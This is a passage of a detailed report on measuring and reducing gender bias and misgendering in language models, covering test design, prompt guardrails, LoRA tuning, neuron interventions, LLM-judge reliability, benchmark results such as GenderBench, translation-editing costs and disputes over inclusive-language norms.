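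3. Did the test use several wordings? Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, asked eight models whether they agreed with 200 stereotypes, using five questions with the same meaning. In 17.1% of cases, the answer changed with the wording. Some of this would have happened anyway. In a matched comparison, answers varied in 10.5% of cases across three wordings and in 6.3% across three identical calls, although the temperature was zero. Using more wordings needn't cost more, either. With 200 answers per model, an audit with a single template missed the score for the full set of prompts by 10.6 percentage points on average. Spreading the 200 answers at random over many templates reduced the error to 1.9 points.

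4. Has someone read a sample of the outputs? The sample should include texts that the program marked correct, since those are where a later *he* or an added "actress" would go unnoticed. If people agree with the program on 90% of 200 randomly chosen outputs, the margin of error is about four percentage points. A random sample may contain very few neopronouns, so each pronoun set or type of inclusive form needs a sample of its own. The readers should include people who use the forms in question.

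5. Are avoidance and over-use reported separately? For pronouns, this means giving the shares of right, wrong and missing pronouns for each set, which lets readers apply whichever rule they prefer. For neutral wording and neomorphemes, it means including inputs that shouldn't change, such as a sentence about a table or about someone's sister, and counting how often the model changes them.

6. Could the model have trained on the test items? All three pronoun datasets are public, and a model that has seen them may do better on them than on new text. Subramonian and colleagues left out closed models partly for this reason. Shan and colleagues warn that newer models may have seen some of their prompts, which come from older public datasets. They argue that comparisons between models are still useful, but that holds only if all the models had similar exposure, which outsiders can't check. A practical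 test is to write new items with the same design and different names, and see whether the score drops. A clear drop suggests memorisation, provided that the new items are no harder than the old ones.

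## Testing whether a fix works

A developer who finds that a product assumes people's gender can add instructions to the prompt, train the model further or alter its internal computations while it runs. Whichever fix the developer chooses, the test has the same outline:

1. Run the unchanged product on a fixed set of inputs and score the outputs. These scores are the baseline.
2. Make one change and keep everything else the same, including the model version and the rest of the prompt.
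3. Run the same inputs again and compare the scores.

If two things change at once, the comparison can't show which of them mattered. Finkley and colleagues suspect that later training helps explain why GPT-5.1 wrote masculine animals more often than GPT-4o did, but they can't rule out differences in the original training data or model design.

The scores should cover the harm that a fix might do as well as its intended effect:

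| Measure | Inputs it needs | Example of a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender assumptions (the intended effect) | The text leaves a person's gender open. | A surgeon becomes *he*. |
| Over-use of neutral forms | The text states a person's gender or pronouns. | Maria, who uses *she*, becomes *they*. |
| Errors about stated gender | The same | Maria becomes *he*. |
| Text quality | All of them | The summary leaves out a decision. |

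Since both runs use the same inputs, an evaluator can also compare the outputs pair by pair to count how many summaries the fix repaired and how many it spoiled, which can't be worked out from the overall error rates. If the share of summaries with an error falls from 26% to 14%, the fix may have repaired 12 summaries in every hundred and spoiled none, or it may have repaired 20 and spoiled 8.

### Instructions written with native speakers

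In *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications*, Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues (2025) tested a fix that consists only of extra prompt instructions, which they call guardrails. They wrote separate guardrails for 42 languages and dialects, because English advice such as "use *they*" doesn't carry over to many other languages.

Ten native speakers of each language rated how far they agreed with gender-inclusive writing advice based on Microsoft's style guides, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.2, with 4.7 for English, 3.7 for German and 3.4 for Hebrew. The German speakers disagreed mainly about the gender star, which the main regulatory body for German spelling hasn't accepted. A Croatian speaker compared the effort to "trying to install a jet engine onto a Harley-Davidson".

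The researchers then revised the guardrails. The German one recommends neutral words, such as those ending in *-kraft* or *-personal*, and plural nouns for general statements. It allows the star only if the user has already used it, and it requires the model to use a real person's preferred pronouns. Non-binary people, whom these pronouns affect most, made up only 2% of the survey's participants. That is about eight people across all 42 groups, so most groups can't have included one.

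The test task was summarising meetings. GPT-4o wrote transcripts of 20 imaginary meetings in each language. Some participants were men, women, non-binary or genderfluid, and for others the transcript was supposed to leave the gender open. After native speakers had corrected the transcripts, GPT-4o summarised each one with and without the guardrail. In 27 languages, three native speakers then rated the summaries for gender assumptions, for gender mistakes (contradicting a gender that the transcript gives) and for quality from 0 to 2:

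| Human rating | Without the guardrail | With the guardrail | Languages that improved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries with a gender assumption | 70% | 24% | 96% |
| Summaries with a gender mistake | 26% | 14% | 54% |
| Average quality | 1.7 | 1.8 | 65% |

The guardrails clearly reduced gender assumptions, and the summaries didn't get worse overall. The results for gender mistakes are much less even. Mistakes rose slightly in Spanish, Hungarian, Dutch and Ukrainian, and sharply in Russian. With 20 transcripts per language, a single summary accounts for five percentage points, so the small increases may be due to chance. The Russian one is harder to dismiss. (The main text lists Russian among the slight increases, but the appendix calls its increase very large.)

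The survey scores gave little indication of these problems, because speakers can agree with advice that a model then applies badly. The Russian and Ukrainian style guides both scored 4.5 and the Spanish one 4.7, all above average.

The 70% baseline is probably higher than it would be in most products. Both prompts included the instruction "Name and specify the gender of all participants first", even though some participants' gender was impossible to know. An ordinary summariser gets no such instruction and would probably make fewer assumptions about gender, so a guardrail would have fewer to correct. The comparison is still fair because both runs used the same instruction, but the drop in other products would probably be smaller than 46 points.

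The study also doesn't separately score over-use of neutral forms. Sitaram and colleagues count neutral language as misgendering when the system has a user's gendered pronouns. But they told their LLM judge that a mistake means referring to someone as a *different* gender. By that definition, a summary that called every participant "the person" would contain no mistakes and no assumptions.

### What the LLM judge would have concluded

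GPT-4o also rated the summaries, using the same three measures. To compare its ratings with the human ones, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, whose formula is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Suppose people find a mistake in 20 of 100 summaries and the judge also marks 20 summaries as having a mistake, but only 6 summaries are marked by both. They agree on those 6 and on the 66 that neither marked, so *p*ₒ is 0.72. *p*ₑ is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.72 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.125.

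The real values were as follows. The human figure for mistakes is calculated from the published average of 0.75:

| Rating | People with each other | Judge with the majority of people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender assumptions | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Gender mistakes | about 0.80 | 0.14 |
| Quality | 0.63 | 0.03 |

A team that relied only on the judge would have reached the right conclusion about gender assumptions, because the judge's results also showed that they fell in every language.

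The judge's results would have misled the team about gender mistakes. In all five languages where people found more mistakes, the judge reported fewer, while it reported slight increases in Italian, Indonesian, Vietnamese and Thai. The team would have released the Russian guardrail and perhaps spent its time revising the Italian one.

The judge's average quality scores stayed level or rose slightly, much like the human ones. But a kappa of 0.03 means the judge's scores gave almost no information about *which* summaries people considered worse. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all the ratings are the same, as they were here, but people still reached a kappa of 0.63.

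In a further test, the judge saw both versions of a summary and picked the better one. It preferred the guardrail version in every language, both for assumptions and for mistakes. However, in the printed prompt for mistakes, the question is which summary makes gender *assumptions*, so the two results aren't independent. For quality, the judge's choice depended on which summary came first. An evaluator can detect this by presenting each pair in both orders, and then count only the verdicts that stay the same.

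### Tuning a model on Polish examples

*Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* uses instruction tuning, which trains a model further on requests paired with ideal responses. Experts in Polish linguistics rewrote passages from laws, news, parliamentary debates and other texts by hand. One rewrite changes *pianistów* ("pianists", masculine) to *pianist\*ów/ek*, which combines the masculine and feminine endings. The training set has 23,532 passages for proofreading and 1,728 for translation between Polish and English. The proofreading test has another 5,278 passages.

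The researchers tuned seven open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, three of them multilingual and four adapted to Polish. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which makes tuning much cheaper. A model stores what it has learned in large grids of numbers called weight matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix *W* as it is and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose scaled product the software adds to it:

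*W*′ = *W* + scale × *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 32 columns and *A* has 32 rows, the training adjusts only 2 × 4,096 × 32 = 262,144 numbers, or 1.6% as many. The number 32 is the rank. (The Polish study used a rank of 128.)

The best model was Bielik-11B, a Polish one. These are its proofreading scores:

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 | BLEU |
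| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untuned, short instruction | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 39.1 |
| Untuned, with examples | 1.09 | 4.57 | 1.76 | 52.9 |
| Untuned, with detailed guidelines | 1.60 | 13.62 | 2.86 | 55.8 |
| Tuned, short instruction | 63.93 | 56.26 | 59.85 | 95.2 |
| Tuned, with detailed guidelines | 52.30 | 51.59 | 51.94 | 94.8 |

Tuning made a very large difference, but the untuned model was at a disadvantage. The short instructions were only a request for something like an inclusive version of the text and didn't specify the kind of forms required by the test. The untuned model's BLEU score of 39 also shows that it rewrote much of the text when it should have changed only a few words. Tuning therefore taught the model both which forms to use and how to leave the rest alone. The detailed guidelines helped the untuned model a little but made the tuned one worse.

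Even after tuning, 36% of the model's changes didn't match the reference (64% precision), and it missed 44% of the required ones (56% recall). Its BLEU score of 95 suggests that it left the rest of the text mostly intact, but an unedited input can also score well on BLEU, and the results don't include that baseline.

The precision score also doesn't show how many of the unwanted edits were errors about people whose gender is stated. *Less is More* (Majczyk, 2025) gives *Polscy siatkarze wygrali Mistrzostwa Świata* ("Polish volleyball players won the World Championship") as an example of a sentence that a model should leave alone. The sentence is about the men's team, so adding a feminine ending to *siatkarze* ("volleyball players") would change the meaning.

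Majczyk won a competition on the same proofreading task by tuning Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, on consumer graphics cards. The winning F1 was 60.39, about half a point above Bielik's. That lead could be due to chance, because F1 varied with a standard deviation of 0.94 points when Majczyk ran the same tuned model three times. A later version with a rank of 32 averaged 62.83, a clearer improvement.

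A score after tuning is also hard to interpret without one from before. *IHLC at LT-EDI 2026* (Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan, 2026) used LoRA to tune a model for inclusive rewriting in English. The tuned model scored 80% on each of three measures: removing gender assumptions, neutrality and quality. The paper gives no scores for the untuned model, so it's unclear how much the tuning contributed.

Tuning can also make a model worse at the task it was tuned for. The Polish researchers tuned separate versions of their models for translation, and these are the BLEU scores for four of them with instructions in Polish:

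| Model | Polish to English, before | After | English to Polish, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bielik-11B | 47.6 | 55.2 | 41.5 | 34.3 |
| PLLuM-12B | 43.5 | 55.0 | 32.1 | 27.5 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 53.7 | 10.8 | 23.8 | 26.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.0 | 10.4 | 7.0 | 26.1 |

The researchers conclude that tuning works for translation into English but not into Polish. They suspect that the small set of translation examples overwrote some of what the model already knew about translating into Polish. The results for Bielik and PLLuM fit this conclusion, but the two Mistral models improved in translating into Polish and lost most of their score in translating into English. A team that had tested the Mistral models only on translation into Polish would have missed the loss. The study didn't test how tuning affected fluency, coherence or meaning.

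For translation, a good prompt may be enough. *Prompt-Based Gender-Inclusive Polish-English Translation* (Wróbel, 2025) describes the system that won the competition's translation task, which used a newer version of Bielik-11B without tuning and a prompt that combined detailed instructions with examples. Its chrF score was 88.24 for translation into English and 79.88 into Polish, so producing inclusive forms was again harder than removing them.

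### Switching off neurons

*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) reports an attempt to control gendered wording from inside two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each layer of these models contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron produces a number, called its activation, for every token. The researchers ran masculine, feminine and neutral English sentences through the models and looked for neurons that responded more to one kind of sentence than to the other two.

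The activations were compared in three ways. For example, an invented neuron might have an average activation of 0.6 in neutral sentences and 0.2 in the others, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both, and be active (above zero) for 40% of the tokens in neutral sentences and 20% in the others.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in standard deviations | (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.5 | 0.8 |
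| Difference in the log odds of being active | ln(0.4 / 0.6) − ln(0.2 / 0.8) | 0.98 |
| Difference relative to the other sentences | (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.2 | 2.0 |

The researchers combined the three measures into one score. They assigned a neuron to a category if it scored highest there and passed several minimum values, such as 0.5 for the difference in standard deviations. Most of the neurons they found for Qwen were in the first six layers.

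To get neutral output, they switched off the masculine and feminine neurons and left the neutral ones on. A prompt asked for a neutral rewrite both with and without this change, so the comparison shows what switching off neurons adds to prompting. It added almost nothing. The table gives neutral words as a share of all words written:

| Model and test set | Prompt only | Prompt and neurons off | Change in points |
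| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5, larger set | 14.2% | 14.4% | +0.22 |
| Qwen2.5, smaller set | 6.4% | 6.4% | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1, larger set | 22.4% | 22.1% | −0.31 |
| Llama 3.1, smaller set | 10.1% | 10.1% | 0.00 |

Even the gain of 0.22 points apparently came from shorter responses, since Qwen wrote an average of 2.08 neutral words per response in both cases. The same thing happened on a larger scale with LAPE, an older method for choosing neurons, which raised the share by 5.81 points but the average number of neutral words only from 2.08 to 2.15. An evaluator should check the count before trusting a change in a ratio.

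You et al. argue that their method's strength is precision, because it changes the target words without affecting the others. But one of the results behind this claim has the wrong sign. When the prompt asked Llama for masculine wording, switching off neurons raised the share of feminine words from 0.89% to 1.54%, but the table lists this as a fall of 0.65 points.

The human ratings are more favourable. Two people rated 200 rewrites without knowing which method had produced them. On average, the share that expressed only the requested gender rose from about 86% to 97%. These ratings combine masculine, feminine and neutral targets, so they don't show how much the neutral rewrites improved. The share that kept the original meaning fell by 2.75 points on average, but one rater saw a small improvement while the other saw a drop from 93.4% to 85.9%.

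The published examples suggest that switching off the neurons makes the rewrites less fluent, but nobody rated their fluency. When asked for a neutral version of a sentence about a fireman, the model with the neurons switched off wrote "The firefighter rescued the child escape and ensured their safety." With the prompt alone, it wrote a correct sentence. The prompt-only outputs also contain slips, such as a repeated "said", so a few examples aren't enough to show how large the effect is.

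A related technique, activation steering, adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's activations. Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan used it for a different task, responding to prejudiced statements. Weak steering had little effect, while strong steering made the model repeat itself and run words together, as in "exhibitimpulsivenessandheedcaution". All 47 outputs in their test began with "People of all gender identities". In one case, "Boys are careless" became a claim that people of all gender identities lack awareness and responsibility. This output would pass a test that counts gendered words, although the model only extended the insult to everyone.

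### Choosing between the fixes

| Fix | Effect | Side effects | What the operator needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt instructions | Summaries with gender assumptions fell from 70% to 24%. | Gender mistakes rose in five languages. | Control of the prompt |
| Tuning | F1 for Polish proofreading rose from 0.42 to 59.85. | Some models tuned for translation got worse in one direction. | The model's weights or a tuning service, training examples and computing power |
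| Switching off neurons | Neutral wording hardly changed. | Raters found slightly more changes of meaning; fluency is unknown. | The model's weights and software that alters activations |

These effects come from different tasks and languages, so their sizes aren't comparable. The Polish study provides the most direct evidence because it tested prompts and tuning on the same model and passages. Tuning was far better for proofreading, but the untuned Bielik, prompted with guidelines and examples, did best at translation into Polish. These models are small, and stronger models follow long instructions more reliably, so tuning may give them less of an advantage.

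Prompting is the sensible place to start because it works even when a model's weights are secret, and an operator can undo it at once. Guidelines made models translate more neutrally, but prompting also has side effects. Examples that helped GPT-4 write correct Italian schwas also led it to misplace more of them than a different example format did. Tuning makes more sense when a model keeps getting a particular form wrong despite clear instructions and someone can supply thousands of good examples. Switching off neurons is still mainly a way to study how models represent gender.

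An operator who uses a company's model over the internet should also repeat the whole test whenever the company updates the model, because a guardrail that works with one version may work less well or cause new mistakes with the next.

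## What the scores say about bias in deployed models

A score for inclusive language rarely justifies telling customers that a chatbot isn't biased, even after the company has tested it and corrected the worst errors. The score may show that the model can write inclusively on request, does so by default, respects stated pronouns or treats people equally, but evidence for one of these claims isn't evidence for the others.

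### Four different claims

Suppose that a hospital uses a model to announce new staff:

| Claim | Request | Answer that would refute the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It can write inclusively on request. | "Announce our new surgeon in gender-neutral language." | "He joins us on Monday." |
| It writes inclusively by default. | "Announce our new surgeon." | "He joins us on Monday." |
| It respects stated pronouns. | "Announce our new surgeon, Alex, who uses *xe*." | "They join us on Monday." |
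| It treats people equally. | The same request for several surgeons with similar careers | The women are "caring" and the men are "brilliant". |

A model may write a fully gender-neutral announcement when asked and still use *he* when the request doesn't mention gender. Always writing *they* would avoid this, but it will be wrong for people who use other pronouns. A model that gets everyone's pronouns right may still praise women for warmth and men for skill.

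*Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) describes a case of unequal treatment that checking pronouns wouldn't reveal. The researchers varied the gender in their prompts and had an LLM judge rate the persuasive texts that models wrote. The judge rated Llama 3.3 70B's texts as more communal (warm and caring) in the female condition and more agentic (assertive) in the male one.

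NEO-GATE and mGeNTE mostly test whether a model can use gender-inclusive language when asked, the French question-answering experiments test what it writes by default, and MISGENDERED and RUFF test whether it keeps using the pronouns it was given. None of them tests whether a model writes equally good reference letters for women and men.

### From a benchmark to a product

Even a well-supported claim applies only to the conditions of the test. A product can differ from a benchmark in at least four ways:

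- **System prompt.** A standing instruction raised Mistral 7B's share of neutral or inclusive German answers from 12% to 42%. A score for the bare model therefore says little about a product with its own instructions.
- **Language.** The guardrails that Sitaram and colleagues tested reduced gender mistakes in about half of the languages but increased them sharply in Russian.
- **Task.** Llama 3.1 70B did better at rewriting Italian with the schwa than at translating into it.
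- **Model version.** A developer can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. When Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) tested Microsoft Copilot for *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, it indicated only that it used a model from the GPT-5 family. An outsider can't match a published score to a product like that.

### Do short tests predict longer texts?

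Researchers have studied the difference in task most directly. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, compared a typical short test of gender bias with three longer tasks people might actually give a model. The short test gave the model the start of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next. The longer tasks were to write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a certain job, a persona for product research, and a reading exercise for someone learning English. All of them used the same 40 occupations, half mostly female and half mostly male.

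The researchers calculated three scores for each task. For each occupation, *m* is the share of male results, *f* the share of female results, *s* the share that fits the stereotype and *a* the share that contradicts it:

neutrality = average of |*m* − *f*|

skew = average of (*m* − *f*)

stereotype = average of (*s* − *a*)

Zero means no bias on all three, but they measure different things, as an invented example with two occupations shows:

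| Characters in the texts | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% of nurses and 90% of mechanics are men | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| All nurses and mechanics are men | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the short test were a good substitute for the longer tasks, both would rank the models in a similar order. These are the rank correlations between them, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship:

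| Longer task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average correlation is only 0.12. The longer tasks didn't predict one another either, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18. Someone who used the short test to choose the least biased of three sizes of Llama 2 would have been right in three of nine comparisons, as often as expected from guessing. Lum and colleagues reported similar results in a 2024 version of the paper.

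However, the comparison with the short test covers only seven models, all now old. With so few, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. It is better evidence that these short tests are unproven as substitutes than that they contain no information. The scoring also discards any text without *he* or *she* pronouns, so a model that always wrote singular *they* would get no score.

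Later studies had similar results. Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, found that widely used methods rank the same models differently. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, tested whether a model's answers to direct questions match what it writes. They asked 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States who usually performs each of 22 jobs and household tasks. Eight models, including GPT-5.1, answered the same questions and wrote media content, such as a film or podcast, about a person performing each role. The writing prompts didn't mention gender.

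The models' direct answers were close to the survey, with an average correlation of 0.81 for the five general-purpose models. Characters in the generated media were more often male than those answers would suggest. On a scale from −2 (male) to +2 (female), the average shift was −0.72, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.10 to −0.34. Part of this shift comes from the scoring, because a direct answer could fall anywhere on a five-point scale while a character counted as −2, 0 or +2. Scoring both on the same three points left about three quarters of the shift.

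The shift was significant for prompts in Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, but much smaller and not significant for English prompts about people in India, Kenya or Nigeria. A company that tested its product only in English could have missed it. Masculine grammar can't fully explain the shift, since Swahili and Yoruba pronouns don't show gender.

### When a model departs from the stereotype

Training a model to be fair may create new differences in how it treats people. Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, gave three GPT models 40 short phrases in the style of a schoolchild and asked for the writer's name, age and gender. Some phrases fitted stereotypes of girls, such as having a favourite doll, and others stereotypes of boys, such as having a Superman figure. The models answered ten times for each phrase. All ten of GPT-3.5's answers gave a girl as the writer of a phrase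 about playing football with a cousin called Michael.

The researchers coded a girl as 1, a boy as 0 and a non-binary writer as 0.5. Their "inclusivity index" is the average distance between the answer and the stereotype:

index = average of |stereotypical answer − actual answer|

The name is misleading for anyone interested in inclusive language. A model that made every Superman fan a girl would score 1 on those phrases, although it would still be assuming gender. (The prompt asks for a gender, so a model can hardly avoid naming one.)

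Bolzoni and Capraro repeated the test in 2026 with ten newer models. The first three rows below come from the original study:

| Model | Index for "girls'" phrases | Index for "boys'" phrases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.050 | 0.535 |
| GPT-4 | 0.043 | 0.312 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.250 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.098 | 0.093 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.115 | 0.120 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.065 | 0.275 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.158 | 0.391 |
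| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.311 | 0.013 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.315 | 0.038 |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.250 | 0.000 |

The older GPT models often attributed "boys'" phrases to girls but rarely did the reverse. GPT-5.5 doesn't show this asymmetry, and neither do Claude Fable 5 or the three models left out of the table (Llama 4 Scout, Grok 4.1 Fast and Copilot). Sonnet and Mistral still do, although Sonnet's result isn't significant without the three pairs of phrases that state the writer's gender. Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen have the opposite asymmetry. The 2024 results therefore don't generalize to most of the models tested two years later.

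Both studies also asked whether it was acceptable to harm someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In 2024, GPT-4 gave an average of 1 for abusing a woman and 4.2 for abusing a man, but about the same for torturing either. Fulgu and Capraro suggest that developers had trained the model to be sensitive to issues that are central to debates about gender equality, which include abuse more than torture. GPT-5.5 fits this explanation less well because it had a large gap for both:

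| Model | Abuse a woman | Abuse a man | Torture a woman | Torture a man |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.04 | 6.10 | 1.22 | 5.44 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.79 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 5.10 |

GPT-5.5 had looked even-handed on the phrases, so the result of one test of equal treatment didn't carry over to another.

The researchers measured the asymmetries but only inferred their cause. Fulgu and Capraro didn't compare the same model before and after fairness training. Diversity sometimes came up when GPT was prompted to explain its answers, but a model's explanation is weak evidence of what produced its answer. Bolzoni and Capraro also point to research in which people were more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman, so models may have learned part of the pattern from human writing. The moral question is also far from ordinary use, so it can reveal a difference but not how often a user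 would encounter one.

### Results across use cases

Pikuliak (2025), in *GenderBench*, tried to cover more ordinary uses. The suite has 14 tests with 60,469 prompts, and Pikuliak ran it on twelve models in March 2025. This table gives the lowest and highest results for some of the scores, on a scale where 0 is least biased and 1 is most biased:

| What the model does | What the score measures | Range |
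| --- | --- | --- |
| Decides whether to hire a candidate | Difference in acceptance between men and women | 0.00–0.03 |
| Answers medical questions | Difference in accuracy between male and female patients | 0.00–0.02 |
| Writes references and other business documents | Difference in stereotyped vocabulary | 0.00–0.02 |
| Judges who is right in a couple's conflict | Preference for the man or the woman | 0.13–0.63 |
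| Invents a character with a given job | Match between gender and stereotype | 0.57–0.84 |

The models did well in most decisions but relied heavily on stereotypes when inventing characters. This difference isn't visible in the models' averages over all the scores, which were all between 0.13 and 0.17.

In tests that compared men and women directly, the models treated them equally or favoured women. They invented more female than male characters, took the woman's side more often in conflicts and gave women a slight advantage in some decisions. GenderBench (2025), the project's results page, calls this an "overcorrection". Pikuliak's paper does not establish which stage of training produced it.

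These findings seem to conflict with Kazemi and colleagues' results on male characters. This may be partly because GenderBench uses only English, and Kazemi and colleagues found little shift in English for the three countries outside the United States. The tasks also differ, as one involves character profiles and the other film scripts.

Most of GenderBench's 14 tests use a single prompt template, and many cover only men and women. None checks whether a model uses neutral wording, neomorphemes or someone's stated pronouns, so a model could do very well on all of them and still use language that isn't inclusive.

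### What is known about current models

Bolzoni and Capraro's results are among the few published gender scores for the leading models of 2026, and they cover stereotypes and moral judgments. No results appear to have been published for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Fable 5 on neomorphemes, neutral translation or neopronouns. These models' default behavior is especially hard to guess because it depends on the habits that developers train into them as well as on ability.

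Developers' own documents may not fill the gap. Lum and colleagues note that Google and Anthropic reported results for earlier models on BBQ, a test of stereotyped answers. A BBQ question might describe a boy and a girl who stayed behind to talk to a teacher and ask which of them was good at maths. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Stereotyping is worth testing for, but the answers don't show which pronouns the model would use for either child, or for a child whose gender isn't given.

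### Evidence of harm

Benchmarks count errors in text, but measuring how those errors affect people takes a different kind of study. The clearest measurements come from translation. In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) had 88 people correct translations by Google Translate. Participants edited some translations to refer to a woman and others to refer to a man, and different people produced the two versions of each translation.

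The table shows the total editing time in hours and minutes and the number of sentences changed, out of 250 for each gender. "Clear" means that the English showed the person's gender:

| Target language, editors and text | Time, feminine | Time, masculine | Changed, feminine | Changed, masculine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Italian, professionals, clear biographies | 2:58 | 2:11 | 142 | 83 |
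| Italian, professionals, ambiguous talks | 2:33 | 1:27 | 226 | 58 |
| Italian, professionals, ambiguous biographies | 2:38 | 0:57 | 243 | 70 |
| Spanish, professionals, ambiguous biographies | 2:13 | 1:13 | 242 | 93 |
| German, professionals, ambiguous biographies | 2:12 | 0:30 | 228 | 40 |
| Italian, students, ambiguous biographies | 2:08 | 0:29 | 242 | 38 |

On average, the feminine versions took about twice as long to edit as the masculine ones. They also needed an average of 3.2 times as many edits in the paper's results, although the figure in its summary is four times. The gap was smallest when the English made the gender clear, which suggests most of the extra work came from the system's masculine default.

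Savoldi and colleagues then estimated what the difference would cost a customer. If translators charged by the amount of editing, the Italian texts would cost €202.63 in the feminine and €177.30 in the masculine. This estimate is fragile because the assumed price per word jumps when the edit rate passes 10%, and the feminine versions averaged 10.92%. If translators charged by the length of the original, both versions would cost the same and the translator would do the extra editing unpaid.

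BLEU, a common automatic score, would have been a poor guide to this burden. The researchers scored each translation against a feminine and a masculine reference. The difference between the two scores correlated only weakly with the extra editing (−0.19) and the extra time (−0.18), where −1 would be a perfect correlation.

The study measured time and edits but not their effect on the public, which is inferred. The editors worked on texts chosen because every sentence referred to a person, and ordinary documents contain fewer such references. The study also covers only feminine and masculine forms. Correcting a translation into neutral language or neomorphemes might take longer, especially for editors who don't know those forms.

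There is less direct evidence about the harm of being misgendered by software. Surveys of transgender people link misgendering by other people with psychological distress, but they can't show on their own that one caused the other. A chatbot's mistake may also hurt more or less than a colleague's. The safest conclusion is that the harm is plausible but its size is unknown.

### The dispute over the norm

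All of these scores depend on a view of what a model ought to write, and people disagree about that for serious reasons.

The best argument for inclusive forms is that the masculine generic makes readers think of men. If the neutral *Lehrkräfte* is available and easy to read, using *Lehrer* creates that bias for no benefit. The argument for new forms is even stronger for non-binary people who want a visible form of their own, and attitudes toward new forms can soften with time, as they did toward *hen* in Sweden.

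The Real Academia Española, the leading authority on Spanish, considers the masculine the unmarked grammatical gender, so *los alumnos* ("the pupils") already covers boys and girls. It defended this use in a 2020 report on the wording of Spain's constitution. It regards endings such as *-e* and *-x* as foreign to Spanish word formation and unnecessary. The strongest argument for this position is that hundreds of millions of people can read the same Spanish because they follow roughly the same rules, and a company shouldn't change those rules for users who haven't asked it to.

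In 2023 the Council for German Orthography affirmed that writers should address everyone with respect, but it kept the star, colon and underscore inside words out of the core of German spelling because it was concerned about the grammatical problems they cause, as in *der\*die Präsident\*in* ("the president"). This objection doesn't apply to neutral words or paired forms.

Experiments with readers provide evidence against both the masculine generic and the gender star in the singular. They can't determine how much readability a society should give up for visibility, or who should decide.

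### Rules that apply to AI output

Some governments have set rules on gender-inclusive language for their own institutions. Since April 2024, Bavaria has barred its authorities, schools and universities from using the gender star and similar signs in official writing. An assistant that drafts letters for a Bavarian ministry could therefore write *Bürgerinnen und Bürger* ("citizens") but not *Bürger\*innen*.

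In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It tells US agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and that don't promote ideologies such as diversity, equity and inclusion. Among other examples, the order cites a model's answer that it would be wrong to misgender someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Fulgu and Capraro had reported a similar answer from GPT-4 in a pilot experiment.

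The order covers only what the government buys, and it doesn't set a rule for pronouns. It lets developers build in ideological judgments that the user's prompt asks for, so an official could presumably still request a text with singular *they*. It is less clear how an agency would treat a model that wrote inclusively by default. A supplier with good evidence that its model can use inclusive forms could therefore still have reason to switch them off unless a user asks.

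### How the norm changes the result

The same output can be an error under one norm and correct under another. Here are three German translations of "the teachers" when nobody's gender is known:

| Translation | If the test requires inclusive wording | If the test requires standard spelling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *die Lehrer* | Gender assumption | Correct |
| *die Lehrer\*innen* | Correct | Non-standard |
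| *die Lehrkräfte* | Correct | Correct |

A test that counts only gender stars would give a low score to a model that always wrote *Lehrkräfte*, although both norms accept the word. The score of a model that always uses masculine generics is also ambiguous, because the model is biased under the first norm but may be following the rules its users expect under the second. Evaluators can make the results useful to supporters of both norms by reporting masculine generics, neutral words and new forms separately.

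Stories and character profiles raise a similar problem, because a test needs a target for how many nurses should be women. The target could be equal numbers, the actual share in the workforce or the share local people believe to be women. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (2026) criticises tests that measure a model's bias in a language without comparing it to the associations held by speakers of that language. But those associations may themselves be stereotypes, so a model that reproduces them perfectly is locally accurate but not necessarily fair.

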